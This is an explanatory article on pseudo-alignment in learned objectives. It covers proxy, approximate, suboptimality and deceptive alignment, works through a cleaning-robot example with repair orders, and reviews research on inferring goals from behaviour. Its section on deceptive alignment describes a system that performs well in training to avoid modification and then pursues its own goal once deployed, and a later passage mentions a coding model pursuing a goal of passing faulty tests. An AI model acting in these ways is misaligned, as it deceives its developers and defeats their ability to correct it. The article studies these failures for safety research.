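# Mixed and graded pseudo-alignment in a single learned objective

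## The learned objective and the original types of pseudo-alignment

In AI safety research, a trained machine-learning system is called pseudo-aligned if it pursues an objective that agrees with its training objective on past training data, but not reliably beyond that data. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined pseudo-alignment and sorted it into types in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and Hubinger later extended this classification.

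Developers do not set a machine learning model's parameters by hand. They write an objective function, such as a reward or the negative of a loss, and a learning algorithm searches for parameter settings that score well on it. This function is the base objective. The trained model often runs no search of its own. A human designer selected the bottle cap because it keeps water in a bottle, but the cap does not optimize anything. Image classifiers are generally like the cap in this respect.

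Some trained networks, though, might run an internal search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the plan that scores best. The criterion used in this search is the learned objective. The original paper calls it the "mesa-objective", from a Greek prefix used as the opposite of "meta", and calls a system that has one a "mesa-optimizer". Programmers choose the base objective but don't directly choose the learned one.

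The paper offers evolution only as an analogy. Natural selection favoured organisms by their genetic fitness, and it produced humans, who care about food, company and avoiding pain but place little explicit value on the frequency of their genes. Some decide not to have children. Pseudo-alignment concerns the inner gap, between the base objective and the learned one. Whether the base objective captures what the developers wanted is a separate question, which the paper calls outer alignment.

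### Selection by output

Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relation between the two objectives in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where}$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

In the second line, each parameter setting θ carries a learned objective, O_mesa, and the system adopts the policy π_θ (a rule for choosing actions) that does best by that objective. In the first line, training compares parameter settings by how well their policies score on the base objective, O_base. The learned objective appears only in the second line, so if two settings have different objectives but produce the same policy on the training data, they get the same score and the first line gives no reason to prefer either.

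The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, it is equivalent to an objective that gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red. The agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to the blue doors, it is robustly aligned, meaning its learned objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. If it reliably goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned.

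The agent might also just get lost, which is distinct from the other two outcomes. Hubinger explained the difference on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI alignment research, using a variant in which a green arrow marks the exit of every small training maze but appears in the middle of larger ones. If the agent cannot solve the larger mazes, its capability failed to generalize, whereas if it solves them expertly and stops at the arrow, its objective failed to generalize. Watching the agent in the small mazes could not have revealed the second failure.

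Training can fail to distinguish two systems with different objectives even when the environment contains the information needed to tell the objectives apart. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and reward depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp and not the button. But training scores only what a system does, and a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamp light both press the button as often as they can.

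*Risks from Learned Optimization* therefore argues that most systems that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, since many objectives fit the training data and few of them match the base objective everywhere. The number of such objectives does not by itself give a probability, because training does not draw objectives at random. Hubinger said in the AXRP interview that the outcome depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a training method to find some solutions before others. In his account, continued training after release does not solve the problem, because the system still has to act on each new input before it can be corrected.

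### Proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment

A proxy-aligned system pursues a quantity other than the base objective that is causally linked to it in training, and the causation can run in either direction. For example, a cleaning robot whose base objective is a clean floor might maximize the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust back and sweep again. Hubinger and colleagues call this side-effect alignment, because pursuing the learned objective directly raises the base objective. Another robot might maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so the robot cleans the floor to collect it. When it comes across a potted plant, however, it vacuums up the soil. This is called instrumental alignment, because pursuing the base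 objective raises the learned objective in training.

A causal graph can describe both cases. Its nodes are all the attributes of the task, including the two objectives, and an arrow runs from each attribute to any other it affects. Proxy alignment requires a node X that is an ancestor of both O_mesa and O_base in the training distribution, and both objectives must increase with X.

- If X is O_mesa itself, this is side-effect alignment.
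- If X is O_base itself, this is instrumental alignment.
- If X is some third attribute, the system raises X because X raises its own objective, and the base objective rises along with it.

The red-door maze looks like an instance of the third case, since walking up to a red door raises both scores, though the paper does not classify it. The qualifier "in the training distribution" is important because the potted plant adds a path to the dust bag that bypasses the floor, and the training graph had no such path.

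The paper gives several reasons to expect proxies. A system that pursued only the base objective would have to work out, each time it acts, which features of its situation serve that objective. Training can do this computation in advance by building good proxies into the learned objective. In the evolutionary analogy, a child who valued only reproduction would have to reason from a stubbed toe to slightly worse odds of having offspring twenty years later. Proxies can also be simpler to encode, and they may need fewer components, so step-by-step training may reach them first. These arguments are informal, and the paper reports no experiments.

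In approximate alignment, the learned objective is nearly the same function as the base objective and involves no second quantity. The two differ by an error that arises because the system has to represent the objective internally. A network of a given size can represent functions only up to some complexity, so if the base objective is more complex than that, the network can at best approximate it and cannot be robustly aligned. Even where a perfect representation exists, "Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that approximation should be more likely the harder that representation is to achieve. A larger network should make approximate alignment less likely, but it should also make inner search more likely in the first place, so the paper calls large capacity "both a blessing and a curse".

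The definition sets no limit on how much two objectives can differ and still count as "nearly the same". A learned objective that is slightly wrong in every situation seems to qualify, and arguably so does one that is exactly right in almost all situations but badly wrong in a few. A person deciding where to deploy the system would treat these two very differently.

In suboptimality alignment, the learned objective can be very different from the base objective, but a defect in the system's reasoning leads it to perform well on the base objective anyway. The defect might be a shortage of computing power, a bad inference, missing information or an irrational way of deciding. The standard example is a robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans, and scores well, because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learns that this is false,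 it stops. "Risks from Learned Optimization" offers a second example as perhaps more realistic, in which a system knows one simple strategy for its objective that also happens to suit the base objective, but after running for long enough finds a complicated strategy that does not.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that this definition does not cover a robustly aligned system whose mistakes lead to bad results. In suboptimality alignment, the system has the wrong objective but behaves well because of mistakes that training selected for. A robot that knocks over a vase because it misjudged the width of a doorway has so far given no evidence of a bad objective.

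The dirt robot also shows that the causal graph doesn't cover every kind of pseudo-alignment. The paper states the common-ancestor condition as a requirement for pseudo-alignment in general, but the robot's cleaning raises the base objective without changing the total amount of stuff. The two are linked only in the robot's beliefs. The condition is therefore best read as part of the definition of proxy alignment.

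A later forum post, *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, breaks the type into five conditions:

1. The learned objective differs from the base objective.
2. The system's strategy in training nevertheless does well on the base objective.
3. The system does not pursue better strategies for its own objective, because it lacks the knowledge or the physical means.
4. Some strategy exists that would do better on the learned objective and worse on the base objective.
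5. Given new information or new means, the system would switch to such a strategy.

The substantive change is the mention of physical means. The original definition concerns defects in reasoning, whereas the post also covers an office assistant that behaves well while it can only make suggestions in a group chat, then changes course once the company lets it send email and draft press releases. This failure is plausible, but including it makes the category much harder to distinguish from proxy alignment.

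### Deceptive alignment and two later additions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) treats deceptive alignment separately from the three types. A deceptively aligned system has an objective that differs from the base objective, but it models the base objective and performs well on it to avoid modification. The paper gives three necessary conditions: the learned objective extends across parameter updates, the system can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and it expects the threat of modification to end. In the paper's example, an agent whose objective is to reach corner B has two training episodes, which reward reaching corner A, followed by three deployment episodes. If the agent goes to B in training, it is corrected and reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its objective stays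 intact and it can reach B in all three deployment episodes.

Hubinger later added two types to the classification in a post, *more variations on pseudo alignment*. One is corrigible pseudo-alignment. The paper had mostly treated a system as robustly aligned if its objective pointed to the system's own model of the base objective instead of containing the base objective. But if the pointer picks out a non-robust proxy for the base objective, the system is pseudo-aligned. A commenter objected that "point to" is vague and asked how a system that points to a representation of the base objective differs from one that has internalized it, a distinction for which the post gives no test.

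In suboptimality deceptive alignment, a system has a misaligned objective that deception would serve, but it has not yet worked this out. It may not know about deception, may expect deception to fail, or may believe it is fully aligned. Hubinger worries that developers could detect and remove all deceptive reasoning during training and still release a system that becomes deceptive when it encounters the right information. One commenter disagreed about the danger because they expected monitoring to continue after deployment. They also expected a newly deceptive system to be bad at deception, or to try it first where little was at stake, so that people would notice and fix the problem.

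### Whether there is an objective to classify

All of these definitions assume a system with an identifiable objective, an assumption that may hold only loosely for current language models. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that a trained system need not have a learned objective at all. They assumed that internal search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but did not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. One can always define a system's objective as whatever best fits its behaviour, but by that definition every system has an objective, even a brick.

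Recent experiments find something goal-like inside language models, on a small scale. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model as it worked through lists of programming sub-tasks. Three tokens before the model began to write the next sub-task, they could produce a correct description of it more than 90% of the time from the outputs of 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). Transplanting the same signal into a program in another language triggered the same operation about 87% of the time. They propose that the model repeatedly derives the goal from the prompt rather than carrying it forward. However, a user wrote down these sub-goals, so the experiment does not show a learned objective in the 2019 sense, which would come from training and persist across prompts.

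Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether such an objective exists. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. They had a language model navigate grids to a goal square and placed a useless key in some of the grids. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Those figures fit simple distraction about as well as they fit a weak goal of collecting keys.

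*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". It splits models' errors into a consistent part, which a wrong objective would produce, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. The varying share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A stable objective with noisy execution could also produce this pattern, so the result weakens the case for a single wrong goal but doesn't rule one out.

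It can also be unclear whether an objective belongs to a model or to a character it plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author and the AI assistant to a character in the author's story. They write that attributing goals to the model itself "may be fraught" but that attributing them to the character is sensible, though they are unsure how complete this picture is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* drops the single objective and treats behaviour as the product of many patterns that different contexts activate. The types of pseudo-alignment can still be applied to systems like these as hypotheses about how behaviour will generalize, which is a weaker claim than the original one about what a system computes.

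### What the classification leaves open

Hubinger and colleagues call their three types a "basic classification" and write that there is "no complete theory" of what makes a system pseudo-aligned. They give no rule for classifying an objective that fits two definitions, and no scale for measuring how far an objective departs from the base objective. The closest they come is citing earlier work that plotted a learned reward against the true one.

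The original definitions leave two questions open for anyone judging a particular system: whether one objective can belong to several types of pseudo-alignment at once, and whether it can be pseudo-aligned to a greater or lesser degree. The descriptions that accompany those definitions raise both questions. They class deceptive alignment as a form of instrumental proxy alignment, and Hubinger's suboptimality deceptive alignment starts with a proxy-aligned system and adds a gap in what that system knows. *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* allows a learned objective to be a collection of proxies that includes the base objective itself. The 2019 paper also describes a system that is "as aligned as possible" but still not robustly aligned, and systems that begin with proxies and may then become "more robustly aligned". These phrases imply degrees of alignment, but the definitions only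 sort systems into aligned and pseudo-aligned.

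## Deciding which types one objective combines

A single learned objective can be proxy-aligned, approximately aligned and suboptimality-aligned at the same time, because the definitions concern different facts about a system. They answer three questions:

1. Is the target a different quantity from the base objective? If it is, and a causal link joined the two in training, the system is proxy-aligned.
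2. Does the system represent its target inaccurately? If it does, the system is approximately aligned.
3. Does the system's good behaviour depend on a mistake? If correcting the mistake would make the system behave worse, it is suboptimality-aligned.

The question about accuracy is slightly broader than the original definition, which requires the learned objective and the base objective to be nearly the same function. By that standard, few systems could have both a proxy and an approximation error. But a system that pursues a proxy still has to represent it, and can represent it inaccurately for the same reasons, so it makes sense to ask about accuracy whatever the target is.

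The answers are not fully independent. A system whose good behaviour depends on a mistake must either pursue something other than the base objective or represent that objective inaccurately, because better reasoning should on average only help a system that pursues the base objective itself and represents it accurately. A system that depends on a mistake need not have a proxy, though. The robot that minimizes the total amount of stuff in existence cleans only because it falsely believes that cleaning serves this goal, so suboptimality alignment is the only label that fits.

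### Overlaps in the existing definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* combines two kinds of proxy alignment, instrumental and side-effect, in one system in its general case, where a third attribute raises both objectives. The robot that values dust in its bag arguably fits this case better than the purely instrumental one under which the paper lists it, because running the vacuum both fills the bag and cleans the floor. Both kinds concern the target, so this overlap stays within proxy alignment.

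Deceptive alignment can combine two types of pseudo-alignment. The paper classes it as instrumental proxy alignment, but the system's good behaviour can also depend on a mistaken expectation that the threat of modification will end. A system that wrongly expects a later chance to pursue its own objective might cooperate for as long as it runs. The effect of correcting this expectation is uncertain, because the paper predicts that a system without it will either always pursue its own objective or never do so.

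Suboptimality deceptive alignment, from *more variations on pseudo alignment*, combines the same two labels, but here the mistake keeps a proxy-aligned system from deceiving its developers. The mistake can come from ignorance or false beliefs, and Hubinger adds in the comments that training may have constrained the system so that it cannot think about deception at all. The post contrasts this with a myopic system, which makes no mistake by behaving honestly because its goal does not extend far enough into the future for it to gain from deception. The two could behave identically throughout training, but new information would make only the ignorant one deceptive.

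*(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* goes further and suggests that one can say all pseudo-alignment results from proxy alignment, on the grounds that an objective that did well in training without deception cannot be very far from the base objective. The stuff-minimizing robot is a counterexample, because a false belief can make even a distant objective score well. Still, the post usefully describes suboptimality alignment as one way for a pseudo-aligned system to go wrong later. This description separates the system's objective from the reason it behaved well in the past, so one system can be both proxy-aligned and suboptimality-aligned.

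### A robot with three faults

Suppose that the base objective for a cleaning robot is the amount of dust it removes from the floor. Training produces a robot with three faults:

- It values dust in its bag, which is a proxy for dust removed from the floor.
- Its dust sensor misses fine dust, so fine dust counts for nothing when the robot scores its plans. This is an approximation error.
- It wrongly believes that potted soil is not dust. In fact, the sensor would count soil like any other coarse dust.

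The training rooms contained potted plants and hardly any fine dust. Soil was the quickest source of dust, so a robot with this goal and accurate beliefs would have emptied the pots and scored badly. The false belief about soil kept the robot on the floor, so the robot is suboptimality-aligned as well as proxy-aligned. If the rooms had contained no plants, the same belief would have made no difference during training, and the robot would have been only proxy-aligned.

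The robot now has ten minutes in a room with a large potted plant and, on the floor, 6 units of coarse dust and 4 units of fine dust. Each minute, it can pick up either 1 unit of floor dust or 2 units of soil. Only floor dust counts towards the base objective, so the best possible score is 10. The robot collects the coarse dust, finds nothing else that it recognizes as dust, and stops with a score of 6.

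Repairing only the sensor raises the score to 10, because the robot now collects the fine dust too. Repairing only the belief lowers the score to 0, because the robot spends all ten minutes at the plant. Repairing only the goal, so that the robot values dust removed from the floor, leaves the score at 6. The robot still can't detect fine dust, and its belief about soil no longer affects anything, because the soil isn't on the floor.

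The table gives the score after each repair for every possible order.

| Order of repairs | Before repairs | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensor, belief, goal | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sensor, goal, belief | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Belief, sensor, goal | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Belief, goal, sensor | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Goal, sensor, belief | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Goal, belief, sensor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

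Every order of repairs ends with a perfect score, but the score drops to 0 along the way whenever the robot's belief about soil is corrected before its goal. Scores alone would also mislead a developer who repaired the sensor or the goal first. Repairing the sensor first produces a perfect score, but correcting the belief next would produce the worst result in the table. Repairing the goal first seems to achieve nothing, although it makes the correct belief harmless.

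Repairing the sensor is not always safe either. If the room also had a fireplace full of fine ash that the robot could collect at 2 units a minute, the original robot would ignore the ash, but the robot with the better sensor would go to the fireplace and leave the floor dirty. Repairs can also affect each other. A better sensor might register the soil as dust and so also correct the false belief. The score in the original room would then go from 6 to 0 in a single step.

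Experiments with simpler systems show the same kind of deterioration. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared the proxy and true rewards of agents trained on the proxy. As model size increased, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, in some cases suddenly. More precise actions left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward, and better sensing lowered the true reward slightly. Because the experimenters wrote the proxy into the training reward, these results show how greater capability affects agents trained on a proxy, but not how a network acquires one.

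According to a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on present performance. The theorem does not specify how limited a particular system has to be, but it gives a reason to check a system's goal before removing the limits on its reasoning.

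### Interventions that tell the types apart

Systems with different types of pseudo-alignment should respond differently to a repair, so a developer can use repairs as tests. The predictions below are for systems with only one type.

| Intervention | Proxy alignment | Approximate alignment | Suboptimality alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the system correct information about the effects of its actions | No change if its beliefs were already accurate | Little change, because the error is in how it scores outcomes | Behaviour gets worse once the information corrects the relevant mistake |
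| Add capacity and continue training | The proxy may remain, and the system may pursue it more effectively | The error should shrink if the training data reveal it | Better reasoning may expose the mistake and make behaviour worse |
| Separate the proxy from the target, so that they recommend different actions | The system follows the proxy | The system follows the target except where the error changes its choice | The system follows its own objective only if it recognizes the better option |

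In a system with several faults, one fault can hide the behaviour predicted for another. The potted plant test already distinguishes a goal about dust in the bag from one about dust on the floor, but the three-fault robot passes it because it believes soil is worthless. Replacing the plant with an open box of coarse dust would reveal the proxy if the robot can empty the box faster than it can clean the floor. In general, good behaviour when a proxy and the target conflict is evidence against the proxy only if the system knew about the option that the proxy favours.

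Giving the robot information has the same problem. If the robot starts emptying pots after learning that soil counts as dust, the change reveals both a false belief and a wrong goal. If nothing changes, the robot may have the right goal, or it may have failed to understand the message. Because each intervention can alter the system permanently, it is cleanest to run each one on a fresh copy of the original, then run the informative combinations on further copies. For example, testing the belief and the sensor together would catch a repair that is safe only while the other fault remains.

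Adding capacity is the least precise of these interventions. A larger network must still be trained to represent fine dust better, and rooms with hardly any fine dust provide little training signal. It might also plan better or draw inferences that the smaller network missed. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges part of this uncertainty, noting in a footnote that larger capacity has an unclear effect on types other than approximate alignment.

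### When a proxy is a large approximation error

The border between proxy and approximate alignment is unclear because any learned objective can be written as the base objective plus an error:

$$O_{\text{mesa}} = O_{\text{base}} + E$$

Here E is the difference between the two functions. Its size cannot determine which types the objective combines, because the original definition states what causes the error but not how large it can be.

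The robot's sensor shows why it matters whether an error comes from the need to represent the objective internally. One could describe the robot as caring about all dust but measuring it with a sensor that misses fine particles, or as caring only about coarse dust and measuring that perfectly. The first description is of an approximation error. The second is of a proxy, because coarse dust is a different quantity that is causally linked to a clean floor. Both descriptions assign the same score to every plan, so the scores alone cannot distinguish them.

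They do suggest different explanations of how the robot came to have this objective. If a small network could not represent the full category of dust, a larger network with the same training should come closer to it. But training might also favour coarse dust because it is quicker to compute. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that a penalty on computing time can favour a proxy, even over a robustly aligned system that would perform better without the penalty. In that case, a larger network might keep the proxy. Comparing the networks requires training rooms with enough fine dust to reward the better representation. Otherwise both networks could learn to ignore fine dust.

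For someone deciding whether to use the robot, the pattern of the error probably matters more than its origin. If the robot slightly misjudges many kinds of dust, with no overall pattern, it will make some poor choices, and a strong search might still find and exploit its worst errors. But an error that follows one variable the robot can increase, such as soil in the bag, gives it a direct way to raise its score without cleaning anything. Such an error behaves like a proxy even if it was tiny in training. Where the type remains uncertain, a description such as "ignores fine dust" is more useful to a user than either label.

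### Whether contraception shows proxy or suboptimality alignment

Human contraception is a standard example of how an objective produced by evolution can stop leading to reproduction. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* treats sex as a proxy that was reliable before contraceptives existed, so there was no selection pressure for a different goal. *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* classes the same case as suboptimality alignment, arguing that people's objective was always the sensations of sex and that they reproduced because they lacked better strategies for obtaining those sensations. The post argues similarly that a taste for fat and sugar helped people survive until they could produce as much of both as they liked.

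These two readings are mostly compatible, because one concerns what the objective targets and the other concerns why it led to good behaviour earlier. Pursuing the sensations of sex led to reproduction in the ancestral environment, but those sensations are a different quantity from the frequency of a person's genes, so they are a proxy. Whether a mistake was also involved depends on what prevented people from separating the sensations from reproduction. Suppose that somebody explains condoms to a person who cannot make or obtain one. The person's behaviour stays the same, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the obstacle. If the person had suitable materials all along but didn't know what to do with them, then missing information was the obstacle, and the original definition of suboptimality alignment applies.

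The post counts both cases because its definition treats missing physical means as a limitation. But a proxy always works only until the system gets access to a better way of raising it, so if lack of access counts as a limitation, nearly every proxy-aligned system is also suboptimality-aligned. For example, a dust-collecting robot trained in rooms without plants would qualify just because there were no plants to empty.

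In the post's own AI example, a traffic system learns to reduce the number of cars queued at red lights, then gains control of digital road signs and sends drivers on longer routes. The system can now do better on its proxy in a way that harms the base objective, without any change in its beliefs, so "proxy alignment" describes the failure well enough. The post concedes that feedback on total travel time should correct the system, though perhaps not on the first day.

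A third reading separates outer alignment failures from inner ones. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* classes birth control as an outer failure. The ancestral environment had no birth control, so wanting it did not reduce reproductive success there, and even perfect selection for reproductive success would not have removed the desire. The post attributes this failure to the mismatch between success in the ancestral environment and success in the modern one. It treats masturbation as a true inner failure because it was available throughout and probably wasted some effort that a better-optimized human would have spent on reproduction.

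One commenter objected that this definition makes every failure caused by a change of environment an outer failure. Hubinger replied that his own definition of outer alignment covers only the objective function, not the training environment. According to a later update to the post, much of the disagreement was about terminology, because the others were counting errors of generalization as inner failures by definition. Contraception counts as pseudo-alignment in the 2019 sense whether one calls it an inner or an outer failure.

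### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Identifying a mistake requires distinguishing what a system values from what it believes, which can't be done just by watching its behaviour. The three-fault robot leaves plants alone because it values all dust and wrongly believes that soil isn't dust. A robot with accurate beliefs that values dust but not soil would leave them alone too. If both were given correct information about soil, the first robot would stop leaving plants alone, while the second would behave as before.

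Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result about this problem. They were concerned with inferring what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if

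$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy π and any reward function, a compatible planner exists, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always return π. So even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state cannot rule out any reward function from that knowledge alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show what is at stake for an assistant that has to act on a guess about the reward. Regret is the value lost by following a policy π instead of the best policy for a reward R. Using an earlier theorem, they show that for every policy the assistant might choose, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible:

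$$\max_R \operatorname{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) \geq \frac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\operatorname{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given pair, and they find three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
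- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward function.

An observer learns nothing about goals from any of these. Giving a reward of 1 for whatever happens would also let a brick count as having an objective. Nor can an observer use simplicity to distinguish a sensible pair (p, R) from its reverse, with the signs of both the planner and the reward flipped. For the robot, the reversed explanation is that its reward penalizes dust in its bag and its planner always chooses the plan with the lowest reward.

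The simplicity argument is less secure than the basic theorem. It depends on a "reasonable" programming language, a term without an agreed definition. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting how much detail it takes to describe human biases. A small robot could have a much simpler true explanation. Even then, the reversed pair would be about as simple as the true one.

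### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

The problem becomes much easier if the observer knows how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a standard result that if the agent plans in a known, approximately optimal way, and the environment and discount rate are also known, its behaviour identifies the reward up to a state-dependent potential, an adjustment that leaves the agent's policy unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, what an observer learns will transfer to new ones even without fully identifying the reward. But suboptimality alignment is a fault in the agent's planning, so assuming near-optimal planning would rule out what the observer is looking for.

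Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried weaker assumptions. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because an agent that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes the negative of that reward, and both plan consistently. They therefore added either the assumption that the agent is close to optimal or a set of tasks for which the observer already knows the reward. In simulated navigation tasks with short-sighted, overconfident and otherwise biased agents, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, the neural network representing the planner introduced inaccuracies that outweighed this benefit.

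*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, but proposes learning the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. Neither method transfers easily to pseudo-alignment. Developers know the base objective on every training task, but treating it as the learned objective would assume what they are trying to find out. They would need other systems that plan in much the same way as the one under test and whose learned objectives they had established independently.

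Another option is to accept a range of possible answers. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and ask what its past behaviour implies about its choices in a new environment. In their example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments, and an observer wants to know which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two internal models can agree on all the training data and still lead to opposite choices for these patients.

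The observer can rule out a treatment only if the AI prefers the alternative under every internal model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest possible preference for each treatment over the other, on a scale whose lowest value is −1, and only a positive value would rule out the other treatment.

| Assumption about the medical AI | Smallest preference for treatment 1 | Smallest preference for treatment 0 |
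|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate beliefs about training, known objective | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Objective is a proxy that closely tracks the known one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Objective is a proxy with no known relation to it | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Even the most favourable row does not rule out either treatment. The other rows show how much less the observer can infer after allowing separately for a mistaken belief or a proxy. Bellot and colleagues also treat imperfect optimization as a separate relaxation, so their assumptions roughly match the three diagnostic questions. A system with several faults would presumably leave an even wider range. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range, though not always enough to predict its choice.

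Choices between deliberately constructed alternatives can reveal more than ordinary behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure. The person prefers a path to the left, wrongly believing the robot will reappear on the right if it leaves the grid on the left. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are correct will conclude that the person values the left edge for itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each path by the reward along it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. The false belief then affects the estimate, and the inferred reward remains correct.

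They prove that this separation works if a reward function can represent the person's preferences and the person compares short paths by imagining the future that follows each one. A similar test for the cleaning robot would have it choose between short recordings, some of which show soil going into the bag and the dust count rising. If the robot prefers those recordings but never goes near a plant on its own, its belief is probably at fault.

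Interventions also add evidence, but they require their own assumptions. If both robots are told that soil counts as dust, and the three-fault robot goes to the plant while the other stays on the floor, this suggests that only the three-fault robot valued soil. That inference requires that the message changed the robot's beliefs but not its goal. Even then, the reversed explanation remains possible, because a robot whose goal is to keep dust out of its bag, but which always picks the worst plan for that goal, would also go to the plant. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the robot will do, but it matters if a developer extracts the apparent goal and gives it to a better planner, or repairs the planner while leaving the goal in place.

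A language model's goal and beliefs are often both uncertain, so *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls attributions based on behaviour "very underdetermined". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reduce this uncertainty by stating the payoffs in the prompt. They gave models decisions about kidney-disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments, using 500 cases in each domain and asking for 16 different outputs per case. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others for a decision under equivalent rules, such as acting above a probability of 33% or treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

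Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that a stable belief can explain a capable model's choices across different prompts. The evidence helps separate beliefs from goals only to the extent that the model adopts the stated payoffs. A model could follow those payoffs in every test and still pursue a proxy in tasks without stated payoffs.

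## Several goals in one system, with weights and contexts

A system can pursue the base objective and several proxies at once, and the simplest description of how it chooses between them is a weighted sum. Let G₀ be the base objective, G₁ to Gₙ the proxies, and s the situation. The system takes the action

$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=0}^{n} w_i(s)\,\mathbb{E}[G_i\mid a,s]$$

Each expectation is the amount of a goal that the system expects action a to produce, and each weight w_i(s) is how much that goal counts in situation s. If the weights are constant, the system trades its goals off at the same rates in every situation. If they depend on s, a proxy can dominate in one kind of task and have no weight in another.

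*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard method for inferring goals from behaviour. The method fits a sum of this kind with fixed weights and treats the weights as the agent's utility function. However, a weight means little without the unit of its goal. Counting bottle caps in dozens instead of singly multiplies their weight by twelve without changing any of the agent's choices.

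A weighted sum also assumes that a large enough gain on one goal can make up for a loss on any other. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues that some requirements should not be traded off this way. For example, a privacy violation should not become acceptable because the answer is helpful. The paper is about how AI systems should choose, but the same problem arises in describing a learned objective. If a system never reveals private data, however useful the answer, any finite weight on privacy gives a wrong prediction once the benefit is large enough. It is more accurate to describe the system as first discarding the actions that break the rule, then maximizing the weighted sum over the rest.

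### Rarely relevant and context-dependent goals

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 post by Mallen and Shlegeris, distinguishes two ways a goal can affect only some of a system's behaviour. The system may always have the goal but seldom get a chance to act on it. For example, a coding model might always have the goal of passing faulty tests, but this affects its behaviour only when a task contains faulty tests. Or the goal may be context-dependent, so that the system has it only in certain situations.

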